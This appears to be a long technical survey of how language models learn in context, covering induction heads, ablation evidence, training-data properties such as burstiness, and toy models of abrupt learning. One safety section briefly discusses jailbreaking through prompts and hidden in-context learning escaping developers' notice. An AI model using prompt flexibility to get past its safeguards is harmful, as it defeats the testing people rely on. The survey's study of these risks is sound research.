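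An intervention can test where the model combines the examples. If the model uses a lookup, it reads each label separately at the final arrow, so each label token must hold both the label and the mood of the sentence before it. If it assembles a classifier in advance, it reads a single summary at the arrow, and changing one label token after that summary had formed would have no effect. If it recognises the pairing, some signal at the arrow should represent that pairing. Copying the signal from an otherwise identical prompt with swapped labels should then reverse the answer to any new sentence, even though the labels in the original prompt stay the same.

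Gao and Gao tested for a lookup in Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. They copied only the attention values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 from a prompt with swapped labels, and this reproduced 86% of the swap's effect. Changing the mood of one example sentence moved the answer by 2.87 nats, and the keys at the label tokens in the same layers carried 2.35 of those. Replacing the sentence with another of the same mood and length moved the answer by only 0.08 nats. These results fit a lookup, in which the keys hold the moods and the values hold the labels. About 60% of the effect of changing a sentence's class passed through the heads that perform the lookup, so other routes may contribute.

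### Late tools and unsuitable models

Experiments of this kind depend on methods that were new when GPT-3 appeared. Bakalova and colleagues cite work from 2020, 2021 and 2022 for the causal interventions they use. Elhage and colleagues noted that an earlier project had tried to reverse-engineer vision models, but that no comparable project existed for language models. These dates suggest that the late arrival of these methods delayed the explanation, though neither paper states this. A first hypothesis evidently did not require them, since Elhage and colleagues found induction heads largely by analysing the weights of their small models.

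Better tools changed the conclusions. Cho and colleagues had proposed that each label token gathers information about its own example and that the model then combines these tokens to answer. Zeroing these connections hurt performance, which showed that they mattered. Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the connections were enough in Gemma-2 2B, a Google language model. They kept only the connections from each example's input to its output, and from those outputs and the new input to the final arrow. Along every other route, they replaced the model's internal values with values from prompts made of random words.

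The model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming the capitals of countries. Restoring connections between the examples brought all five tasks to at least 90% with ten examples in the prompt. The proposed mechanism was real, but removing its connections could not have shown that it was incomplete.

Language models also have many layers and MLPs, which Olsson and colleagues said make it much harder to pin down the circuits mathematically. They therefore relied on observing 34 transformers during training and on more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They worked at Anthropic, which had trained the models itself, so they did not have to wait for public checkpoints.

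Smaller models were easier to analyse but often could not do the tasks. Brown and colleagues had found that the benefit of examples grows with model size, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described few-shot learning as mostly absent in GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights. Even in 2026, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* excluded Pythia models below 410 million weights because they performed too poorly. None of these sources links the weakness of small models to the late explanations, but the link is plausible because a researcher cannot find the circuit for a task that the model fails.

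Newer small models have partly removed this obstacle. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies how models complete three-token patterns. Llama 3.1 70B exceeds 95% accuracy with two examples, while Gemma 2 2B needs up to ten to reach a comparable level. Gemma's slower improvement lets researchers observe how the circuit develops as examples accumulate.

### One name for several abilities

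Olsson and colleagues could use small models because they studied token-loss difference, which improves even in models far too small for most few-shot tasks. They acknowledged that few-shot learning had received more attention, partly because a single model that could do many tasks without further training changed the economics of the field. Research on the best-known mechanism therefore used a different measure from most behavioural studies, and later experiments showed that the two measures can depend on different attention heads.

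Few-shot learning also involves more than one ability. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) contrasts earlier attempts to describe one procedure with more recent findings that models learn different strategies under different training conditions. Bakalova and colleagues needed different sets of connections for different tasks, even within one model. Two explanations that appear to conflict may therefore both be right about the cases they were based on. This may have slowed agreement, which is again an inference, but the dispute over linear regression is consistent with it. Anwar and colleagues think that resolving the dispute will require separating the factors that influence which algorithm a model learns.

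Researchers who look for a few decisive heads may also find none, because many weak heads can share a step. Gao and Gao found about ninety heads sharing the lookup, none of which directly added more than 0.2 nats to the answer.

### Why the gap matters for safety

Anwar and colleagues want an explanation because in-context learning can change a model's behaviour after its developers have finished testing it. Without understanding how it works, developers cannot easily predict whether a prompt will bring out dangerous new capabilities or get past safeguards. Users already exploit it for "jailbreaking", getting a model to do things its safety training should prevent. Olsson and colleagues had a similar worry about long prompts. They also pointed out that if a model can run a learning process of its own, in-context learning is an obvious place for that process to go unnoticed, "whether or not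 it does so today".

Millière (2023) is more pessimistic in *The Alignment Problem in Context*. A language model is useful because it adapts to instructions in the prompt, but attackers can exploit the same flexibility with hostile instructions. He argues that developers cannot remove this vulnerability without severely reducing what the model can do.

Some theoretical work supports this. Anwar and colleagues discuss a proof that a relatively small transformer can approximate any continuous function given the right prompt. If trained language models had that property, no safety training could make every harmful task unreachable. But the proof uses hand-chosen weights and unrealistically long prompts, so it does not show that ordinary training produces such a model. Anwar and colleagues also hope that understanding better how training affects in-context learning would let developers strengthen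 or weaken it. Whether that would help depends largely on whether harmful and useful tasks rely on the same parts of the model, which prompting alone cannot establish.

They end with eight research questions. Small-model experiments suit some of these much better than others:

| Question, shortened | What small models can contribute |
|---|---|
| Can the existing theories explain the full range of in-context learning in language models? | Little, because much of that range is missing from small models |
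| How does it differ from other kinds of learning? | Comparisons on labelled examples, but hardly on feedback or explanations |
| Which learning algorithms can transformers carry out on a prompt? | Direct tests, since researchers can calculate what each algorithm would predict |
| Which artificial settings resemble language modelling but remain manageable? | Candidates, which researchers must then compare with language models |
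| Which functions can a model learn from a prompt? | Tests of whether training finds the solutions that theory allows |
| Can studying the internals lead to a general account? | Fairly complete circuits, but for one task at a time |
| Which properties of large text datasets produce the ability? | Experiments that vary one property and hold the others fixed |
| How do the stages and settings of training affect it? | Effects of data, size and training length, but little about instruction tuning |

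Small models best suit the questions about algorithms and data, but Anwar and colleagues warn that tasks such as linear regression may be too simple for the findings to carry over. To check the findings about data, they suggest measuring whether large text collections have the properties that mattered in small experiments, such as words that occur in clusters. Where a property is hard to measure in ordinary text, as task diversity is, they suggest training language models on artificial text that varies it, to see when the models begin to learn in context.

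## 2021 to 2022: induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by comparing attention-only models, which have no MLPs, with zero, one and two layers.

With no attention layers, a model can predict the next token only from the current one, so it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer lets it combine the current token with an earlier one. If "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", a head can make "mind" more likely, a pattern Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. In their one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, raising the probability of whichever token they attended to. Copying is a primitive form of in-context learning, because a name that has come up once is likely to come up again. But these heads copy a token to any place where it would be plausible, regardless of what came before it the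 first time.

### The circuit in two layers

In a two-layer model, a head can use what came before. Take the text "A B C A", in which each letter stands for an arbitrary token and a special start token comes first. The circuit predicts "B" as follows:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one before it and writes a record of that token into the residual stream. The position of B now holds both its own token, B, and a record of its predecessor, A.
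2. In the second layer, the induction head at the last A forms a query that matches any position whose record is A.
3. The key at B contains that record, so the head attends to B.
4. The value at B carries the token B itself, and the head uses it to raise B's logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability.

According to *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), the previous-token head changes A's vector when copying it. The induction head can therefore distinguish a position that follows A from one that holds A.

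For the matching step, the score that position i gives to position j is roughly

score(i, j) = e(tᵢ)ᵀ W e(tⱼ₋₁)

where e(t) is the vector for token t and W combines the weight matrices of the two heads. The important part is the index j − 1, because the head compares the current token with the predecessor of each token in the text. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the induction head builds its keys from another head's output.

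Suppose a match scores 6, the start token scores 3 by default and everything else scores 0. The last A then distributes its attention like this:

| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | 3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | B | A | 6 | 0.95 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.002 |

If full attention to B would add 4 to B's logit, the head adds about 3.8. This raises B's odds about 45-fold relative to a token whose logit the head doesn't change.

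At position 3 the current token is C, which has not occurred before, so no record matches. The head then puts 0.87 of its attention on the start token and about 0.04 on each of the other three positions. Attending to the start token adds little to the head's output, because that token's value vector is small.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads still attended where the account predicts. Their weights also fit the account. Copying and matching both require a matrix that relates each token mostly to itself, which tends to give the matrix positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both steps. These eigenvalues are good evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some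 tokens it should copy.

The real circuit was somewhat more complicated than the simple version. A software bug had hidden some of the connections in the original analysis. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much the simple version leaves out. Redwood replaced the heads' attention with idealised rules in similar two-layer models. Attending only to the previous token prevented 99% of the increase in loss that removing the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches, or to the start token if there are none, prevented about 65%. Letting the rule match two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points.

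Some models can also produce the same behaviour in another way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of heads that find the earlier A, copy its *position* to the last A and attend one place further on. This works only if the residual stream contains positional information, and in their own models it did not.

### Why one layer is not enough

An induction head would continue "A B D C A" with B and "D B A C A" with C. In a one-layer model, a token's key depends only on the token and its position. B and C are in the same places in both texts, so at the last A, each head divides its attention between them in the same ratio both times, and no single head can attend more to B in the first text and more to C in the second.

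A very large one-layer model could get round this by using many heads. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how large it would have to be. Their proof uses the model to solve a communication problem. Alice knows k bits, Bob knows a number between 1 and k, and Bob has to name the bit at that position after one message from Alice. Alice and Bob together write a text in which every second token is one of Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and the text ends with another question mark. A model that can do induction will then output the bit Bob wants.

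With only one layer, no token affects the key or value of another. Alice can therefore summarise her half of the text for each head as one weighted average and one total weight, and Bob can add his own half. The length of her message is proportional to

heads × width of the vectors × bits of precision

But no message shorter than k bits can work for every choice of bits, so this product must grow in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, with precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

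*Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) shows what the previous-token head contributes. The task is to look up a key in a list of key-value pairs. If each key shares a position with its value, one layer with a single head and vectors of four numbers can do it. If the key and value are in neighbouring positions, a one-layer model's size must grow faster than the vocabulary. A previous-token head turns the second arrangement into the first by copying each key to the position of its value.

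### The prefix-matching score

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens so that they could identify these heads in models with MLPs too. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

To measure prefix matching, they generated 25 random tokens, repeated them four times after a start token and recorded each head's attention. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) spells out the calculation for a sequence of L different tokens repeated to a length of 4L:

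prefix-matching score = (1 / 3L) × Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i, j + 1)

Here a(i, j + 1) is the attention from position i to position j + 1. The outer sum runs over positions L + 1 to 4L, since nothing in the first L tokens has occurred before. The inner sum runs over every earlier position j that holds the same token as i. Researchers average the result over several random sequences. A head scores 1 if it puts all its attention on the right tokens, however it divides that attention among the repeats. The last A in the example above would contribute 0.95.

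In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best heads in eight small open models scored from 0.87 to 0.98, while a random head would be expected to score about 0.01. Researchers have also adapted the score to other kinds of data, including speech tokens in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026).

In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. A high prefix-matching score alone therefore does not make a head an induction head.

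### The abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. Some were small models with one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and 200 checkpoints each. Six "full-scale" models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion weights, with 14 or 15 checkpoints each. The rest were small models trained only on books, and models with a modified design.

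In every model with more than one layer, token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Olsson and colleagues put this "phase change" at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, but at 1 to 3 billion for the small models. For large models, it came perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. After the change, predictions kept improving past about the 50th token of a text, where they had largely stopped improving before.

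Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, as did a small bump in the training loss, the only place where the curve did not flatten steadily. The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so a visible bump means that many of them changed at once. The one-layer models had no bump and formed no induction heads, and their token-loss difference never grew much.

Individual predictions changed as expected from induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. But it became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". A general improvement in language ability would hardly explain why that prediction got worse.

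The timing is weaker evidence than the count of 34 models might suggest. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. Something in the data could therefore have set the timing, although models trained only on books went through the same change. In the small models, the learning rate was also still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window of the change. The full-scale models' checkpoints were too far apart to show whether induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. Even if they did, something else could have caused both.

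Token-loss difference also ended up nearly the same in a tiny two-layer model and in one with 13 billion weights. Larger models predicted better throughout, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the measure does not cover. Few-shot accuracy rises strongly with model size, so the measure does not capture most of what makes large models better at few-shot tasks.

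### Moving the change

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared-key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

new k(j) = σ(α) × k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) × k(j − 1)

Each head learns its own α, which the function σ turns into a share between 0 and 1. If the share is close to 0, the key at B in "A B C A" is almost entirely the key of A, while the value is still that of B. A single layer can then perform induction, which normally takes two layers.

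With smeared keys, a one-layer model went through the phase change and a two-layer model went through it earlier than usual, as expected if induction heads cause it. This is better evidence than timing alone because it comes from an intervention. However, smeared keys help with any pattern that depends on two neighbouring tokens, not just induction. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms too.

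### Removing the heads

Ablations provided the strongest evidence. Olsson and colleagues tested each head in the small models at each checkpoint. They ran the model once and saved its attention weights, then ran it again with the head's output set to zero and every other head using its saved weights. This isolates what a head contributes to the prediction directly or through the values of later heads. But it hides the role of previous-token heads, which contribute mainly by directing the attention of induction heads. The paper's appendix reports ablations in which the attention weights could change.

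In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the difference. Those heads help with ordinary prediction, and without them the earlier text can improve predictions more. A rise in token-loss difference can therefore mean a model has become worse.

In attention-only models, the result is easy to interpret because the logits are essentially a sum of one contribution from each head and one from the current token. Removing a head is therefore a reasonable way to measure its share of in-context learning. In models with MLPs, removing a head can also disrupt the layers that process its output.

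Two results did not fit the induction-head explanation, and Olsson and colleagues could not account for either. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head largely reversed the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of the full-scale models. Larger models have more heads, and ablating each head takes more computation, so a full set of ablations takes about 21 times as much computation for a model ten times larger.

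### From copying to analogy

Most few-shot tasks require more than literal copying. For induction heads to explain them, they would have to complete patterns by analogy: after A\* followed by B\*, a token similar to A should lead to one similar to B. Olsson and colleagues looked for such heads in their 13-billion-weight model and described three:

- A copying head repeated names and phrases from earlier in the text. Its prefix-matching score was 0.75.
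- A translation head scored 0.85. Given a sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in the earlier languages that should come next, even where the word order differed.
- A pattern-matching head scored 0.94. It processed lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line names a month or a colour and an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type, when spreading it evenly over four equally common types would give about 25%.

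The pattern-matching head does something close to the lookup described earlier for the foo and bar prompt. All three heads also met the strict definition on random tokens, so the same head can do both literal and more abstract matching. A plausible reason is that earlier layers give similar things, such as the same word in two languages, similar vectors, which the head then matches as it would match identical tokens. But Olsson and colleagues chose these heads as examples and did not remove them to see whether the model needed them.

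### How strong the evidence was

Olsson and colleagues graded each line of evidence for the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and improvement appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys move the change | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
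| Removing the heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
| Examples of abstract matching | None | None | Plausibility |
| Explanation from the weights | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Similarity of small and large models | Not applicable | Not applicable | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning as strong and causal in both kinds of small model, and medium in large ones. "Medium" seems generous for the stronger claim about large models. That claim rests mainly on induction heads and in-context learning appearing together across 14 or 15 checkpoints per model, and they acknowledged that larger models have room for other circuits that might form at the same time.

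The strong claim is that induction heads, including those that match by similarity, carry out most in-context learning in large language models. If so, much of in-context learning would be a search for similar cases in the prompt rather than mesa-optimisation, of which Olsson and colleagues saw no sign. The claim makes several predictions that they could not test in large models:

- Removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores should eliminate most of the token-loss difference, while removing the same number of other heads should not.
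- If the claim also covers few-shot learning, removing them should sharply reduce few-shot accuracy, even on abstractive tasks, whose answers do not appear in the prompt.
- In-context learning should not develop much before induction heads do, and training that prevents the heads from forming should largely prevent it too.

The results of these tests depend on how researchers identify induction heads. If "similar" can mean any relation, almost every head that uses earlier examples would count as an induction head, and the claim would be almost impossible to disprove. Researchers can avoid this by choosing heads based on their scores on random tokens, before they know how those heads behave on the task.

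Later experiments tested the second prediction directly, on tasks that copying cannot solve. Induction heads may not fully explain even copying. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top induction head from a Pythia model with 70 million weights, and the model's copying score fell by 1.41, but removing the MLP in the same layer lowered the score by 2.16.

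## 2022 to 2023: which training data produce in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues trained their models on ordinary text, and every model with more than one layer formed induction heads. Their experiments therefore could not show which properties of text matter for in-context learning. Chan and colleagues investigated this by training transformers on artificial sequences and varying one property at a time.

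### Pictures and labels

In the task described earlier, a transformer with 12 layers and about 830,000 weights had to label a ninth picture after eight labelled ones. The pictures came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character normally kept the same number as its label throughout training, so the model could label every ninth picture from memory. Earlier research on few-shot learning had usually reassigned the labels for every sequence, which forces a model to use the examples.

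Chan and colleagues mixed two kinds of sequence. In a "bursty" sequence, the character in question appears three times among the eight examples. A second character also appears three times, so the model cannot succeed by giving the most common label. A non-bursty sequence consists of characters picked at random. With letters standing for the pictures, the two kinds look like this:

```
Bursty:      Q 41   M 7     Q 41    R 903    M 7     M 7     W 250    Q 41    Q ?
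Non-bursty:  T 18   H 622   B 377   K 1490   F 85    Y 731   D 1204   N 56    J ?
```

The answer to the first is 41, which a model can find by looking up an earlier Q or by remembering from training that Q is 41. For the second, the model has to rely on memory, because J is not among the examples. With 1,600 characters, only about one random sequence in 200 includes the character being asked about among its examples.

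The tests with new characters and with familiar characters missing from the examples separate these two strategies.

### The effect of each property

| Property | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Burstiness | The share of bursty sequences | More in-context learning, less in-weights learning |
| Number of classes | 100 to 1,600 characters, then 12,800 | More in-context learning, less in-weights learning |
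| Changing labels | The number of possible labels per character | More in-context learning |
| Variation within a class | One fixed picture, the same picture with noise, or 20 different drawings | More in-context learning, less in-weights learning |
| Skewed class frequencies | Zipf exponents from 0 to 3 | Both kinds of learning at an exponent of 1 |

In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) repeated the burstiness experiment with 13 kinds of network. Without bursty sequences, all of them stayed at about 50% on the in-context test, the same as guessing. When 90% of sequences were bursty, the best GPT-2-style transformer reached 94% by step 30,000, but its accuracy later fell.

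Even when Chan and colleagues kept 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning required a large number of characters. Having more characters makes each one rarer and gives the model more to memorise. Rarity does not fully explain the effect, because the model trained on 1,600 characters memorised more slowly even at the same number of exposures per character. The team reached 12,800 classes by rotating and mirroring the pictures. Some characters look the same when rotated or mirrored, so a few pictures ended up with several labels, which may have contributed to the further improvement.

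In the experiments with changing labels, a character could have different labels in different sequences but kept the same label within each sequence. This made memorized labels unreliable, while the examples in the sequence remained just as useful. Similarly, a word with several meanings tends to keep one of them throughout a text.

Variation within a class hampered memorisation more than in-context learning, which surprised Chan and colleagues. Different drawings of a character make it harder to recognise, which should hamper both.

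In all these experiments, each character was equally common over the whole of training, and no model stayed good at both kinds of learning. Language models plainly do both. Chan and colleagues therefore tried a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare:

p(class of rank x) ∝ 1 / x^a

Here a is the Zipf exponent, and a = 0 makes all classes equally common. With 12,800 classes and a = 1, the most common class accounts for about 10% of draws and the top ten for 29%, while the class in the middle of the ranking comes up about once in 64,000 draws. Models trained on this distribution memorised the ten most common classes but never the rare ones, and they still learned new classes from context. With a = 3, the top three classes account for 97% of draws, and in-context learning disappeared.

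The in-context test used to show this coexistence compares only the scores of the two labels in the prompt. When the models trained with an exponent of 1 could choose any label, they often gave one that was not in the prompt, so they could use the examples but did not always do so. The best exponent may also depend on the rest of the training setup.

### The same effects in two layers

Chan and colleagues did not analyse how their models found the answers. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced the main effects in a network small enough to study in detail. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer MLP that turns their output into a label.

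Instead of pictures, Reddy used artificial vectors of 63 numbers. Each class k has a random centre μₖ, and each item is a noisy copy of it:

x = (μₖ + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

Here η is fresh random noise, and the denominator keeps the length of the vector close to 1. Every property that Chan and colleagues varied, apart from changing labels, becomes a single number:

| Parameter | Meaning | Usual value |
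|---|---|---|
| K | Number of classes | Varied, often 256 to 1,024 |
| L | Number of labels, each shared by several classes | 32 |
| N | Labelled items in a sequence | 8 |
| B | Copies of the final item's class among them | Varied, often 1 |
| ε | Variation within a class | 0.1 |
| a | Zipf exponent | 0 |

More classes, more copies and more variation again favoured in-context over in-weights learning, and an exponent of 1 again allowed both. But whenever some of the sequences were non-bursty, Reddy's network eventually relied on labels stored in its weights. This is the better solution for such data because it works on every sequence, whereas looking up the label in the context works only on bursty ones. Chan and colleagues' larger model learned in context even with 10% non-bursty sequences, so the outcome depends on more than which solution is best in the end.

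Reddy proposes that the network learns to memorise and to use the context at different speeds, and once either has brought the loss close to zero, little error remains to drive learning of the other. More classes and more variation slow down memorisation, while more copies speed up learning from context. With skewed frequencies, the network soon memorises the common classes, but the many rare ones keep causing errors until it learns to look up labels in the context.

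Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, proved a version of this for simplified attention-only transformers. Once the model has memorised the usual pairs, the gradient that trains its induction head shrinks to roughly this fraction of its original size:

f_r + (1 − f_r) × f_v

Here f_r is the share of questions about tokens too rare to memorise, and f_v is the share of the other questions whose answer differs from the usual one. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction head forms more slowly. If both are zero, almost no gradient remains. Repetition makes the head form faster because, in long sequences, the gradient grows in proportion to the number of times the relevant pair appears, so three copies roughly triple it.

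The proofs cover rare classes, changing labels and burstiness, but they assume idealised token vectors and fixed value matrices. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests another reason burstiness might help. Induction heads emerge later when contexts are long. Repetition brings related items closer together, which could have the same effect as shortening the context.

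### The plateau and the sudden drop

To study when in-context learning appears, Reddy added sequences of entirely new classes with random labels. Only the examples in the prompt can answer these, so the network now had a direct incentive to use them, unlike in Chan and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy on new classes rose slowly for a long time and then jumped to 100%. Reddy tracked four internal measures through training:

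- the attention each token pays to the previous token in the first layer
- the attention the final item pays to the correct label in the second layer
- the attention the final item pays to all the labels in the sequence
- the probability that the network predicts some label from the sequence, right or wrong

The last two rose during the slow phase, as the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the sequence instead of all 32, which raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. The first two rose at the jump, and together they are what an induction head would produce.

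Reddy then replaced the two attention layers with a model that has only three adjustable numbers, β₁, α and β₂, and kept the classifier. Position i attends to position j in proportion to

first layer: exp(β₁ × [j is just before i])

second layer: exp(α × match(i, j) + β₂ × [j holds a label])

The brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. The match is the similarity between the final item and what the first layer copied to position j. This reduced model went through the same sudden change.

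Two experiments tested what leads to the jump. In the first, Reddy fixed β₂ at zero, so that the final item could not favour labels in general, and the jump still occurred. General attention to labels is therefore unnecessary, at least in the reduced model. In the second, Reddy used only eight labels and put all of them in every sequence, so guessing among the labels present no longer helped. Only two of six runs then learned to look up the label, and the other four got stuck. The full network also became unreliable. Learning to guess among the labels present evidently helps the induction head form, but is not necessary.

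Reddy changed the training data and the reduced model but did not remove heads from the trained network. The evidence that the trained network relies on an induction head therefore comes from its attention patterns and its resemblance to the reduced model.

To explain the jump, Reddy simplified further and wrote the loss as a formula with three parameters:

y = α × exp(β₁) / (exp(β₁) + N)

z = ξ × (exp(y) − 1) / (exp(y) + 2N)

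z′ = ξ × exp(y) / (exp(y) + 2N)

loss = log(1 + (N − 1) × exp(−z) + (L − N) × exp(−z′))

The parameter ξ measures how well the classifier can turn a label's vector into a prediction of that label. The first line gives the strength of the match after the first layer has copied each item to the label that follows it. That match determines how much attention the correct label gets in the second layer. This attention in turn determines z, the correct label's lead over the wrong labels in the sequence, and z′, its lead over the labels outside the sequence. Each step feeds into another exponential function, so how much one parameter helps depends on the others.

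With N = 8 and L = 32, some example values show how strongly they depend on each other:

| ξ | α | β₁ | Loss in nats | What the network can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.47 | Guess among all 32 labels |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.47 | Find the correct label but not report it |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 | Favour the labels in the sequence |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 2.73 | Copy items to their labels but not match them |
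| 20 | 5 | 0 | 2.00 | Match items that it has copied only faintly |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | Almost 0 | Look up the correct label |

Training starts with all three parameters at zero. Changing α or β₁ then has no effect on the loss, because ξ multiplies both z and z′. Only ξ has a slope to follow, and it is a gentle one:

(L − N) / (L × (2N + 1)) = 24 / 544 ≈ 0.044

This produces the slow phase. Once ξ has grown, increasing α begins to lower the loss, and once α has grown, increasing β₁ lowers it too. Growth in each parameter makes growth in the others reduce the loss more, so the loss drops suddenly. If L equals N, the initial slope is zero, which fits the runs that got stuck when every label was present.

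The formula ignores randomness in training and interference between vectors. Reddy also points out that the slow phase may be unnecessary in language models that use the same vectors to read and predict tokens, because ξ could be high from the start. The account therefore explains how a two-layer network can improve suddenly, but it may not explain why the language models of Olsson and colleagues did.

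### Whether attention is required

Chan and colleagues also tried recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. They trained a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, a design with a better memory, on the data that had produced in-context learning in transformers. They tried each network with 2 and 12 layers, using 15 combinations of training settings at each depth. None of these 60 runs did better than guessing on the in-context test. The recurrent networks were also no better than transformers at in-weights learning, so a bias toward in-weights learning did not explain the failure. Chan and colleagues concluded that both the data and the architecture matter.

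Lee and colleagues later carried out 1,512 training runs on the task and found that recurrent networks can learn it, though unreliably. When 90% of sequences were bursty, the best simple recurrent network reached 68%, the best LSTM 67% and the best GRU, another recurrent design, 82%. On average, recurrent networks failed, and Lee and colleagues attributed the successes to lucky training settings.

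The best run also did far better than the average one on a simpler task, recalling which of 40 tokens was paired with a given token. The best LSTM reached 74% accuracy after 31 examples, but the average one reached only 16%. Transformers averaged about 80%. Attention therefore seems to make in-context learning much easier to acquire, although other networks can represent a solution.

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, trained MLPs, which have no attention or recurrence. On Reddy's task, with 2,048 classes and four copies of the relevant class, the MLPs reached almost zero loss with about as much computation as transformers. They also moved from in-weights to in-context learning as the number of classes grew, though they needed somewhat more classes than transformers did. This suggests that the data's effect does not depend on induction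 heads. Plain MLPs were much worse than transformers at fitting linear relationships from long prompts, and failed completely beyond 26 examples. *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention* (2026) reports the ability in a system even less like a transformer.

When Lee and colleagues trained models of about 33 million weights on simple children's stories, most architectures showed an abrupt rise in token-loss difference, including some without attention heads. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) found a similar jump in a GRU, a recurrent network without attention, trained on artificial text. The GRU ended up predicting from context about as well as a transformer. Because models without attention can also improve suddenly, a sudden improvement is weak evidence for induction heads unless researchers also examine the model's internals.

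### Which of these properties real text has

Of the data properties that Chan and colleagues tested, skewed word frequencies are the best established in natural language. Natural languages have a Zipf exponent of about 1, the value at which in-context and in-weights learning coexisted in their experiments. They also cite measurements showing that words occur in clusters and usually keep one meaning within a text. Variation within a class has a less obvious counterpart in language, because every occurrence of a token starts out as the same vector. The nearest equivalent may be different words for the same thing.

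Text has these properties, but that does not show that language models learn in context because of them. Han, Simig and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (2023), using an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights. They searched 2.5 million passages of its training data for ones that would change the weights much as training on few-shot prompts would. They then trained the model briefly on at most 2,000 of these passages and compared the result with training on random ones.

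On four of six tasks, the selected passages raised few-shot accuracy more than random passages did. Accuracy was 83% with the selected passages and 76% with random ones on film reviews, and 65% and 47% on spam detection. Accuracy without examples hardly changed on most tasks, so the selected passages seem to have improved the use of examples in particular. The selected passages contained more rare tokens than random passages, as expected from the small experiments. But distant context was also unusually hard to use in them, and Han and colleagues did not vary the two properties separately.

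Evidence on burstiness in real text is weaker. Han and colleagues measured it by the Zipf coefficient *within* a passage, where a lower value means a flatter distribution with more weight on rare tokens. This is a different quantity from the exponent for the training data as a whole. It is also an imperfect measure of repetition, because a passage in which no word occurs twice would have a coefficient of zero, the most "bursty" value.

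*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) compared this coefficient with few-shot accuracy. Developers usually join several documents into one training sequence. Joining related documents instead of random ones lowered the coefficient from 2.122 to 2.107 and raised accuracy from 63.5% to 70.9%. *Structured Packing in LLM Training Improves Long Context Utilization* (2023) also found that grouping related documents lowers the coefficient.

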